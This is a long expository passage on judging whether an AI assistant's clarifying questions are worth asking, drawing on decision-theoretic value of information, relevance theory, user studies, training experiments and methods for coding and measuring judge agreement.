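Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether people take uncertainty and cost into account when deciding whether to ask. In their first experiment, 125 participants each responded to four scenes like the one with the bartender. Customers were either equally likely to want cocktails or soft drinks, or almost certain to want one of the two. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind. Participants could ask what the customer wanted, list all the drinks, or list only the drinks of one kind.

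When there were eight drinks to list, being unsure what the customer wanted multiplied the odds of asking by about five (95% interval: 2 to 12). With only four drinks, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking but multiplied the odds of listing everything by about seven, although that estimate is very imprecise (2 to 42). Unsure people tended to ask when listing everything was tedious and to list everything when it was easy.

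The second experiment was the one with the kitchen cabinets, in which 120 participants rated possible responses from 0 to 100. Besides the number of ways to follow an instruction, it varied the cost of a mistake, which was either low, like opening the wrong cabinet, or high, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The average ratings changed as follows:

| Change in the scene | Asking for clarification | Acting directly |
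|---|---|---|
| From one possible action to two | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From two possible actions to three | No clear change | −7.9 |
| From a cheap mistake to an expensive one | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Ratings for asking jumped once there was any uncertainty and then stayed level, which looked like a threshold effect. Direct action became steadily less likely as uncertainty grew. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the possible actions.

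The evidence for a threshold is limited. Someone choosing at random between two cabinets is wrong half the time, so even the "low" uncertainty was considerable. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat a 5% doubt about a date. The steady fall in direct action may also be partly an artifact, because participants rated each cabinet separately and the chance of choosing any particular one falls as the number of cabinets rises.

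The second experiment also offers little evidence that uncertainty interacts with the stakes of a mistake. Going from one possible action to two raised the ratings for asking by 21.2 points when the stakes were high and by 18.6 when they were low, and the intervals around these figures overlap heavily. The main evidence for an interaction comes from the bar scenes.

To explain those scenes, Tsvilodub and colleagues used *expected regret*. This is how much worse the best available response is, on average, than the response the person would have chosen with full information:

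Expected regret = Σ P(goal) × [utility of the best response for that goal − utility of the chosen response]

It equals the value of a question that would remove all the uncertainty. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret and reaches 50% at a level c:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

The parameter τ controls how sharply the probability rises. They estimated τ at 3.6 and c at 0.18. Putting these and their other average estimates into the formula gives:

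| Scene | Best response without asking | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, unclear what the customer wants | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, fairly clear | List the likely kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, unclear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

With four drinks, uncertainty about the customer's wishes makes no difference because listing everything is safe and takes little effort. The model explained the data better than versions that ignored effort or uncertainty. It matched how often participants asked a question, but it predicted their other responses less accurately. For example, when the customer's wishes were unclear, it predicted no preference between the two shorter lists, but participants favored the kind of drink mentioned last. It may also fail to predict scenes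 in which participants listed everything more often than they asked.

The threshold in the model is so soft that the formula predicts 34% of people will ask even when there is nothing to lose by acting. The bar scenes couldn't test this prediction, since all of them involved some uncertainty. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't apply the model to the second experiment because they had no obvious way to put a long answer and a broken door on the same scale.

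Neither experiment varied the burden of asking. The parameter c might represent that burden, but nobody has checked whether c changes when the asker is in a hurry or afraid of looking incompetent. The experiments therefore support the idea that people respond to the value of an answer, but they don't show that people subtract the burden of getting it.

### Estimating the value with a language model

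In the restaurant example, we could simply list the possibilities and their probabilities. An assistant that deals with open-ended requests has to estimate them. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published a system called REVOIR that uses a language model for every part of the calculation. In their tests on ambiguous questions, it worked as follows:

1. The model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
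2. It drafts an answer to the request and scores it against each possible meaning. The weighted average is the expected utility of answering now.
3. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates how a user with each meaning in mind would reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer, and scores that answer.
4. It subtracts the cost of the messages, which are free up to a chosen number of words.
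5. It asks the best question if that has a higher expected utility than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

If the user can correct a poor answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of answering now. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely meaning. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that chance is 40%.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a list of possible meanings for each. Another language model played the user, and a model judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain instead of expected utility. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at the lowest word limits:

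| | Questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, first answer is final | 1.94 | – | 0.537 |
| Information gain, first answer is final | 1.96 | – | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, user can correct | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Information gain, user can correct | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |

Once users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions, while the information-gain version asked more. At the highest word limits, the total number of questions and corrections per conversation fell from 5.6 to 3.9 for REVOIR but rose from 9.1 to 10.2 for the information-gain version.

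The differences in score are small. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an assistant that had seen the correct answer scored 0.619. The score is also imperfect, since the judge agreed with people's preference between two answers in 41 of 57 cases. The best result without corrections, 0.564, came from a method that sampled 20 responses and took a majority vote on whether to ask. But it asked 5.6 questions per conversation and used more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at any setting. So the evidence that REVOIR reduces the number of questions is stronger than the evidence that it gives better answers.

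More reasoning was not a substitute for the calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did better by answering immediately than with any method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it listed the actors from several versions. The judge didn't penalize long answers, so covering every meaning was a good strategy, just as listing everything was for the bartender with four drinks.

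REVOIR's advantage was larger in the household planning test. It satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR mostly saved questions by skipping those whose answers wouldn't improve its plan.

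*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had described a similar method that January. Its agent chooses from a prepared set of questions with a limited number of possible answers. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts the answers, and updates these probabilities after each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value.

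They tested it on four tasks:

- *Guessing an animal*: the agent chooses from 100 animals by asking yes/no questions, and a correct guess is worth 1.
- *Diagnosing a patient*: the agent chooses from 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10.
- *Recommending a flight*: the agent sees a user's last five choices and predicts which of three new flights they will prefer.
- *Shopping online*: the agent buys a product after the researchers have removed details such as size and color from the request.

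Using GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. Dong and colleagues tuned these for each task and cost, while their own method needed no tuning. For the animal and diagnosis tasks combined, Gemini's results after subtracting the cost of questions were:

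| Cost per question | Net value method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

At a cost of 0.20, the agent would have done better by never asking. It asks only when it expects to gain, so if its estimates had been accurate, asking shouldn't have left it worse off on average. The model probably overestimated what it would learn. Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates makes this worse, since a question can rank highest just because the model has overrated it. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. An evaluator who uses a language model to calculate net value could make the same mistake and approve questions that weren't worth asking.

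### Where the numbers come from

A net value depends on utilities that someone has to supply, so it is less precise than it looks. Dong and colleagues simply decided that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model judge how well an answer suited each possible meaning. In the restaurant example, an evaluator has to guess how much the user would mind a few empty chairs.

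An evaluator often doesn't need exact numbers to judge whether a question is worth asking. With a penalty of 0.07 for asking, a question about the number of people is worthwhile if the chance of six is between 35% and 93%. A question about the date is worthwhile if the chance of the later Friday is above 7%, or above about 2% if there is a deposit. An evaluator who can't say whether that chance is 4% or 6% can still be confident that the assistant should ask when there is a deposit.

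Small changes in the assumed values can reverse other verdicts. If a table with a few empty chairs is worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, the value of asking about the number of people falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the question becomes over-asked. Evaluators should find the value at which the verdict changes and check whether reasonable people might disagree about which side of it the case falls on. If they might, it is better to record the case as borderline than to mark the assistant down.

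### Looking more than one question ahead

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both estimate what the assistant would gain by acting right after the next answer. These estimates can undervalue a question whose answer helps with a later step. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how big the user's teams are but could look up a team's size if it knew the name. Asking "Which team do you mean?" is worth 0.10 if the assistant can look up the size before booking, but nothing if it has to book immediately after the answer.

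If the assistant also had to ask the user for the team's size, the two questions would carry a combined penalty of 0.14 and provide a benefit of only 0.10. The assistant would do better to ask "Is that six people or ten?" in the first place. An evaluator should therefore compare whole plans, including their total penalties, when a question leads to further steps.

In the choice among eight restaurants, the best wording can also depend on how many questions the assistant plans to ask. If it asks only one, halving the list is no better than naming one restaurant. But if it keeps asking until it identifies the right restaurant, halving takes three questions, while naming restaurants one by one takes 4.4 on average. Information gain is higher for halving, so it can be a better guide when the assistant will ask several questions anyway.

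Valuing questions one at a time can also overvalue them. "Is that six people or ten?" and "Which team do you mean?" are each worth 0.10 at the start, but once the user has answered one, the other is usually worth nothing. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the value of the remaining questions after each answer.

### What pragmatics still contributes

The arithmetic comes from statistics and doesn't depend on any theory of language. Van Rooy distinguishes choosing a question from interpreting one, and his 2003 paper is mainly about interpretation. He argues that listeners work out what a question means partly by considering the decision the asker faces. Someone who asks "Who will come to the concert?" wants to hear only about the people they care about.

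This matters for clarifying questions because their value depends on how users will reply. If a booking assistant asks "Who's coming?", the user will probably say "six of us", since the assistant needs only a number. If the user thinks the assistant is about to send invitations, they may list names instead. REVOIR uses a language model to predict these replies. Dong and colleagues limit the possible answers in advance, which makes the calculation easier but leaves out replies that serve the user's larger goal. In one of Benz's examples, someone asks where to buy a train ticket and hears that the other person has already bought one for them. Likewise, a user might tell the assistant that a colleague has already booked a table.

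The calculation also depends on the earlier list of what the request leaves open. If that list omits the later Friday, the calculated value of asking about the date is zero, however large the deposit is.

Finally, a question can have zero value for different reasons, and the value alone doesn't show which one applies. Asking about a window table has no value because the assistant can't choose the table. If the restaurant's only free table seats ten, "Is that six people or ten?" has no value either, but an assistant that asks it has understood the request and only failed to check what was available. Evaluators who want to know what to fix should therefore test relevance before they calculate net value.

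## Counting what the question costs the user

The cost of 0.07 in the restaurant example was an assumption. It has to cover everything the user must do to respond, from reading the question to finding the answer, and the net value calculation subtracts whatever number the evaluator puts in. Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in a 1986 book, is more helpful here because it treats effort as part of what makes a remark relevant.

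### Effects and effort

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) count something as relevant to a person if thinking about it has a *positive cognitive effect*, a worthwhile difference to how that person represents the world. The most important kind is a conclusion that follows from new information and existing beliefs together, but from neither alone. For example, someone who sees their train arriving and remembers the timetable can conclude that it is late. New information can also strengthen a belief, or lead the person to revise or abandon it.

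*Processing effort* is the perception, memory and inference it takes to get these effects. Other things being equal, a remark is more relevant the greater its effects and the less effort it takes. Wilson and Sperber imagine Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, asking her host what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46", which has the same consequences but makes her do arithmetic.

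The theory has two principles. The cognitive principle is that human minds tend to maximize relevance, so people pay attention to whatever seems likely to reward it. The communicative principle is that anyone who openly addresses another person conveys that the remark is *optimally relevant*. The hearer can presume that it is worth the effort of processing and is the most relevant remark the speaker was able and willing to make. For example, if you happen to notice a friend's empty glass, you might conclude that they would like a drink, but you can be fairly sure if they wave it at you.

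Users will therefore expect a clarifying question to be worth reading. Wilson and Sperber also argue that hearers try the easiest interpretation first and stop when they find one that is relevant enough. This makes an ambiguous clarifying question risky, because the user may never notice the other reading. If the assistant asks "How many colleagues are coming?", the user might say "nine" without counting themselves and end up one chair short.

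### Who gains from the answer

Sperber and Wilson (1996) propose in the second edition of *Relevance* that asking a question communicates that its answer would be relevant to someone. In an ordinary request for information, that person is the asker, who also believes that the hearer might be able to supply the answer. But "When did you say you were going to give up smoking?" is a reminder, so its answer is relevant to the hearer. An examiner who asks about the causes of the First World War wants to find out what the candidate knows.

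Most clarifying questions are ordinary requests. The user does the work of giving the assistant information and benefits only later, if the result is better. Mary benefited as soon as she understood her host, but someone booking a table has to trust that answering will lead to a better booking.

This account also explains how a pointless question can harm the user. By asking "Would you like a window table or a booth?", the assistant implies that the answer matters, so the user may expect to get the table they choose. Since the restaurant assigns the seats, the user has spent effort answering and now has a false belief. An evaluator who counts only reading time will miss both.

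Processing effort covers understanding a question, but not answering it. "What's your membership number?" takes a second to read but could take ten minutes to answer if the card is at home. "Should the venue's seating policy preclude a single table, would a divided arrangement be acceptable?" is hard to read, but the user only has to say yes or no. Evaluators should record the two kinds of effort separately because they need different fixes. Rewording a question can make it easier to understand, but to save the user the effort of answering, the assistant may have to look up the information or do without it.

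### Relevance to a person and to a question

Roberts notes two differences between Sperber and Wilson's notion of relevance and her own. They want theirs to replace all of Grice's maxims, including those about how much to say, while hers is meant to have a narrower role. They also don't tie relevance to what the speakers are currently trying to achieve, so in her view they weigh information against effort in absolute terms.

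Relevance theorists can reply to the second point that a person's goals can affect what is relevant to them. Wilson and Sperber define relevance for a particular individual at a particular time, and one of their examples of a conclusion that matters is the answer to a question the person already had in mind.

But something can be relevant to a person without being relevant to the question under discussion. Giora (1997), in *Discourse coherence and theory of relevance*, imagines a speaker who says that Bill, who has an inherited blood disorder, is marrying Susan, and that 1976 was a great year for French wines. If a neighbor has just given the listener a bottle from 1976, both pieces of news may be worth hearing, but they don't make sense together. An assistant could make the same mistake by interrupting a restaurant booking to ask whether the user wants to renew a magazine subscription. The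 user might be glad of the reminder, but the question has nothing to do with the booking. Evaluators still need the question under discussion to decide whether a clarifying question belongs in the conversation.

Giora also describes the opposite case. She once had to begin a lecture by telling her students that she would soon be leaving the university, which they already knew, because it would have been odd to start with the details. The same can apply to a clarifying question that arrives hours after the request. In "About Friday's dinner: is that six people or ten?", the first three words contain no new information, but they remind the user what the question is about, which can make the longer question easier to understand.

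### Evidence from asking strangers the time

If relevance theory is right, helpful speakers should go to some trouble to spare their hearers effort. In 2002, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, tested this by asking people in public places in France for the time. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 often says "3:10", which is less accurate but supposedly easier to process. One time in five is a multiple of five minutes anyway, so the researchers estimated the share of people who rounded as:

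(share of answers that were multiples of five − 20%) / 80%

| Situation | Answers | Estimated share who rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: analog watch | 49 | 97% |
| Experiment 1: digital watch | 38 | 57% |
| Experiment 2: no reason given | 44 | 94% |
| Experiment 2: the asker says his watch is wrong | 42 | 49% |
| Experiment 3: the asker has an appointment in 16–30 minutes | 40 | 97% |
| Experiment 3: the appointment is at most 14 minutes away | 59 | 75% |

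Reading the exact time off a digital watch is easier than rounding it, so laziness doesn't explain why more than half of the people with digital watches rounded. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that they rounded for the hearer's sake. Habit is another possible explanation, and the experiments didn't measure whether rounded times really take less effort to process. In the other two experiments, which are more convincing, people rounded less when an exact time would be more useful, even when they had to infer this from an appointment. This is good evidence that speakers consider what matters to the hearer, but weaker evidence that they consider the hearer's effort.

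The participants were answering questions, as users do when an assistant asks for clarification. A user who is asked "How many people are coming?" might say "about eight", which isn't precise enough if the restaurant charges for empty seats. If the assistant adds "They charge for empty seats", the user has more to read but might give an exact number.

### Comparing without units

In *A review of Relevance* (Levinson 1989), a critical response to the first edition, the linguist Stephen Levinson writes the theory as a formula:

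Relevance = number of contextual effects / cost of the effort needed to obtain them

Levinson doubts that anyone could apply Sperber and Wilson's definition of relevance, which weighs an utterance's effects against the effort of processing it. Sperber and Wilson had warned that effects and effort may not be measurable in the same units, and that effort can depend on a person's mood or tiredness. Levinson also thinks the definition is circular. Relevance depends partly on how many conclusions a hearer can draw, which depends on how much background knowledge they use, but relevance is supposed to determine how much they use.

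In their 2004 article, Wilson and Sperber accept that some aspects of effort and effect, such as how much attention a person gives, probably can't be measured in absolute numbers. But they think people can judge relevance by comparison, much as they can often tell which of two objects is heavier without weighing them. The experiments on telling the time didn't need absolute measurements either, since they tested only whether people would round more in one situation than in another.

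Comparisons are enough to choose between two wordings of the same question. "Is that six people or ten?" and "Could you kindly confirm whether the party will comprise six or ten persons?" would get the same information, so the shorter one is better. Comparisons are also enough to choose between two questions that take equal effort. Asking about the number of people is better than asking about a window table because only the number affects the booking.

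However, comparisons can't determine whether the assistant should ask at all. Asking may lead to a better result, but it takes more of the user's effort than acting immediately. To decide, the evaluator has to know how much effort the improvement is worth. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), an October study of agents that interrupt their users, makes this trade-off explicit:

Utility = reward − λ × attention cost

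λ is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. A rubric covers whether the agent makes its purpose clear, asks one thing at a time, lets the user answer without decoding jargon, makes any action it requests concrete, and keeps the message concise. The effort cost is 1 − r/20, where r is the overall score, so a question that scores 15 has an effort cost of 0.25 and one that scores 5 has an effort cost of 0.75.

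The formula doesn't determine λ, but an evaluator can use it to find the value of λ at which the verdict changes. If a question adds 0.10 to the reward and has an attention cost of 0.25, it is worth asking when λ is below 0.4.

### Effort an evaluator can observe

Evaluators can't see mental effort in a transcript, but they can look for things that are likely to affect it:

| What to look for | How it affects the user | Example |
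|---|---|---|
| Length | More to read, although context can help | The assistant explains the booking system before asking for the number of people |
| Several questions at once | More to read and remember, but fewer interruptions | It asks about the number, date and menu together |
| Options | More to read, but less to write | "Six or ten?" |
| Whether the user can answer | They may have to search or guess | "Does the restaurant require a deposit?" |
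| Whether the user has already answered | They repeat themselves for nothing | It asks for the date again after the user has confirmed it |
| Delay | They wait longer, and the options may change | The last table goes while the assistant waits for a reply |
| Interruption | They have to leave other work and return to it | It sends three messages during a meeting |

In Sperber and Wilson's account of an ordinary request, the asker has to believe that the hearer might have the information. Agents with a quota of questions to fill, like those in *Beyond Correctness*, don't always check whether the user is likely to know the answer. The evaluator should consider what the assistant knew when it asked. For example, it was sensible to ask how many people are coming even if the user turns out not to know.

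A repeated question has no benefit if the assistant already has the answer and no reason to doubt it. Asking again also implies that the assistant doesn't know the answer, so the user may conclude that the assistant ignored what they said. But evaluators shouldn't penalize a repeated question when there is reason for doubt. If the user wrote "six of us" and later mentioned ten names, "So is it ten now?" is a sensible check, because strengthening a doubtful belief is a positive effect in relevance theory. Evaluators should also look for the answer in anything else the assistant has already read, such as a calendar invitation.

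Asking several questions at once is harder to judge. The rubric in *Ask Less, Ask Better* favors messages that ask only one thing, but separate messages mean more interruptions. Suppose 0.05 of the 0.07 cost in the restaurant example comes from interrupting the user, and 0.02 from reading and answering one question. Asking only about the date costs 0.07 and is worth 0.05, so the assistant shouldn't do it. If it is already asking for the number of people, adding the date costs only another 0.02, so the date becomes worth asking about.

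An assistant can ask two questions together when neither answer affects whether the other question is needed. But if it can look up the size of each team, asking "Which team do you mean, and how many people are in it?" makes the user answer an unnecessary second question. The assistant should ask which team the user means, then look up its size.

How much a question delays and interrupts depends on what else the user and the agent are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for missing information leaves the person free to help with other tasks, although a failed search makes the next attempt slightly less likely to succeed. An agent that asks can keep working on other things while it waits. A booking assistant, for example, could check which tables are free before the user replies. An evaluator should therefore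 count only the part of the delay that holds up the task.

The assistant may also know how busy the user is. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks with missing details, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer questions, available while working on something else, or very busy and rarely to be disturbed. The gain per question was higher when the model was told the user was busier. This suggests the model became more selective, but it doesn't show how much real users would mind the interruptions.

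### How users react

*Is That Clear?* (November 2026) compared people who used a language model with and without clarifying questions. Those who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the result. But they didn't trust the assistant significantly more or find its responses significantly more useful (average ratings of 5.6 with questions and 5.4 without, p = 0.15).

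The participants also rated how mentally demanding it was to evaluate the responses. The averages were 3.6 with clarifying questions and 3.8 without, which isn't a significant difference. This rating doesn't measure the effort of answering the questions. The greater satisfaction may not mean that the responses were better, since being asked a question may itself make people feel understood. If it also makes them check the response less carefully, a question could improve their ratings while making them more likely to miss a mistake.

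Earlier evidence comes from search engines, which often show a clarifying question with several answers to click on. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), researchers analyzed ratings of such questions from Microsoft's Bing. One collection contained 1,034 rated pairs of a search and a question. The share of ratings that were "good" rose with the number of options:

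| Options shown | Rated good |
|---|---|
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 85% |

More options take more reading, so if effort were all that mattered, ratings should have fallen as options were added. Questions with two options may have done worst because they often left out what the user wanted. But the collection contained only 22 different questions, and those with more options may have been better in other ways. In a second collection, questions with three options did best and those with two again did worst.

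Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that specific questions satisfy users more than generic ones, which fits the preference for specific requests in human conversation. Their evidence is uneven. Raters called "What would you like to know about ...?" good in 94% of cases in one collection and 75% in the other. For "What are you trying to do?", the figures were 0% and 100%, so the collections probably contained very few examples of that question.

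Rahmani and colleagues cite earlier research in which users were more satisfied with questions when they could foresee a benefit from answering. Relevance theory would predict this, because the user does the work before seeing any improvement. The finding gives the assistant another reason to explain a question whose purpose isn't obvious.

### Training an assistant to use a limited number of questions

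Because a user's effort is hard to quantify, another approach is to limit the number of questions and train the assistant to ask the most useful ones. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026). If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. The table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

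They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as follows:

1. They took a detailed description of a photograph, split it into separate details, and hid between 1 and 15 of them. A language model turned the rest into a natural request.
2. The assistant asked questions, and another model that could see the full description played the user. It answered only what the assistant asked. In one version of the training it answered every question, and in another it could lose patience and stop.
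3. The assistant wrote a new description, and a judge checked how many of the hidden details it contained. This share was the reward.
4. The assistant went through each request 32 times, and the training favored the attempts that recovered more details than average.

The assistant had a limit on the number of questions instead of a penalty for effort in its reward, so it only had to learn which questions were better than others.

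In tests with a simulated user who answered one question per hidden detail, training on patient users raised the share of details recovered from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 15% and the trained one 14%, so the improvement came from asking and not from better guessing. Training with impatient users didn't help the assistant deal with them. When the user could stop early, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 66% of the details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69%.

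The trained assistants were better at choosing good questions than at deciding when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, they generally asked fewer than one per detail and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Their training had given them no practice in deciding whether another question was worth asking.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each person used both the trained and the untrained assistant. The table shows the averages per round, with similarity on a scale where two identical items score 1:

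| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The participants got better results with 43% fewer questions and in 18% less time, but the number of words rose by 37%. An evaluator who counted only words would conclude that the trained assistant was more of a burden. Time is probably the best single measure here because it covers both reading and answering, but it doesn't show how hard people had to think. Pranav M R and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a reduction in mental load.

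They suggest that participants stopped sooner because they felt they had already communicated enough. The longer questions might also have tired them. The better results count somewhat against fatigue, but the study can't rule it out. The task was also unusually easy in one respect, because the photograph in front of the participants contained the answers. Someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast may not have thought about the table, and would have to decide what they want before answering a question about it.

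## Labelling questions with human and model judges

An evaluator with hundreds of transcripts can't apply every test alone, so other people or a language model have to do some of the work. These judges need a coding sheet, a short form they fill in for each question. The sheet splits the verdict into separate items, which lets the evaluator see which decisions judges agree on.

### The coding sheet

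The last column fills in the sheet for "Do you mean this coming Friday or the one after?", assuming the user has no deposit to lose:

| Item | What the judge records | What the judge must see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question under discussion | The question the request leaves open, or several with weights | The conversation before the assistant's question, but not the question itself | "For how many people, and on which Friday?" |
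| Kind of question | Clarification request, dependent question, both or neither | The assistant's question | Clarification request |
| Bearing on the request | Whether any answer would help settle the question under discussion, or whether the user's words were unclear | Everything the assistant knew or could look up | Yes |
| Effect on the action | Which answer, if any, would change what the assistant does | The assistant's tools and instructions, and what it would have done without asking | "The one after" |
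| Already answered | Yes or no, and where | Earlier turns and anything else the assistant had read | No |
| Verdict | Irrelevant, over-asked, well asked or borderline | The stakes, the chance to correct a mistake, and the effort of answering | Over-asked |

The earlier items often determine the verdict. The judge has to weigh the question's benefits against its drawbacks only when an answer could change what the assistant does, including what it looks up next.

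A question the user has already answered is normally irrelevant, since the reply can't settle anything still open. It deserves its own item because it suggests that the assistant lost track of the conversation. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI doctors in online consultations, has a usable rule for this. The judge marks a question as repeated only if it concerns a specific fact, the patient gave a clear answer in an earlier turn, and the patient has reported nothing since that could have changed the answer. A doctor can therefore ask about a fever again after the patient says it came back.

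Some questions that look repetitive are justified. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, tells its judge not to penalize an agent for confirming a date, a code or a dollar amount that the user has just given. The speech recognizer may have transcribed it incorrectly, even if the transcript looks right. This reason rarely applies to an assistant that reads typed text.

*AskToAct* (2025), which trains assistants to ask before they use software tools, has labels for questions that are irrelevant, redundant, imprecise, incomplete, or about something the user has clearly stated. None of these labels fits a question that is relevant and new but not worth interrupting the user for, so an evaluator who used them would miss much of the over-asking.

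The sheet covers only questions the assistant asked. To find under-asking, the evaluator also needs a sample of moments when the assistant acted without asking. For each one, the judge writes the most useful question the assistant could have asked and fills in the sheet for that question.

### Judging without hindsight

If the user answers "ten" to "Is that six people or ten?", a judge who has read the reply may call the question unnecessary, even though "six" was just as likely and would have changed the booking.

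The simplest safeguard is to hide everything after the assistant's question from the judge. *Do we need to answer that question?* (Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz, 2026) used this safeguard to study questions that a conversation raises, whether or not anyone asks them. Annotators saw only the earlier dialogue when they rated how much a question mattered, and the whole dialogue when they judged whether anyone answered it. If a judge can't tell what an assistant's question meant, someone else can read the rest of the conversation and explain the question without revealing the reply.

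*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* omits this precaution and has a language model score relevance from 1 to 5 after seeing the full transcript and a complete version of the user's request. The model could therefore give a low score to a sensible question about a reading of the request that turned out to be wrong.

Hindsight can also distort the question under discussion. In *QUDEVAL*, Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2023) had language models write the implicit question that a given sentence in a news article answers. They told the models not to use ideas that first appear in that sentence, but 34% of GPT-4's questions did, compared with 11% of questions written by crowdworkers. Newer models may be better at this, but it is safer to hide the rest of the transcript from a model when it reconstructs what a request left open.

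The evaluator also can't judge a question just by checking whether the conversation later returned to its subject. Earlier research on news articles and TED talks found correlations of 0.59 and 0.74 between how much a question mattered and whether the text later answered it. In the conversations that Decker and colleagues studied, the correlation was only a third to a half as strong.

User satisfaction is also a poor substitute for the verdict. In *Is That Clear?*, participants who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the responses and were more willing to use them unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

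Judges need the context the assistant had, but they shouldn't see what happened next. Decker and colleagues found that annotators agreed least on television discussions (a kappa of 0.25) and most on radio discussions with several speakers (0.42). A likely reason is that television viewers could see what was going on, while the annotators had only a transcript. Someone judging an AI agent from its messages alone can also lack context. A request for a confirmation number, for example, may look pointless to a judge who hasn't read the instructions that require it.

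### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two judges each mark 10 of 100 questions as over-asked, and agree on 3 of them:

| | Second judge: over-asked | Second judge: not over-asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: over-asked | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| First judge: not over-asked | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judges give the same label to 3 + 83 = 86 questions, so their raw agreement is 86%. This is high almost entirely because of the 83 questions that neither judge marked as over-asked. When one judge does mark a question, the other agrees only 3 times in 10.

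*Cohen's kappa* compares their agreement with what two judges would reach if they used each label equally often but chose the questions at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

1. Both judges would mark the same question by chance 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time.
2. Both would leave the same question unmarked 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 82%.
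4. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22.

If they had agreed on 8 of the 10 questions instead of 3, raw agreement would have risen only to 96%, but kappa would have been 0.78.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is rare. Three annotators in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) judged whether a legal analysis contained certain steps. They agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to nearly every case having the same label, which leaves almost no room for agreement above chance. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing a sample with plenty of both labels and by reporting how often judges agree on each label separately.

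Different versions of kappa aren't comparable either. Randolph's kappa assumes that judges choosing at random would use every label equally often, so with two labels, chance agreement is always 50%. For the two judges above, it gives (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. A reader who saw only "kappa = 0.72" would think the judges largely agreed about over-asking.

### What people agree on

People agree well on whether a request is ambiguous when the alternatives are clear. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two annotators disagreed on only 4 of 80 queries, for a kappa of 0.875. Each annotator also wrote a clarifying question for 20 ambiguous queries. Their wording differed, but their questions asked about the same thing and offered the same options. Both annotators helped write the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

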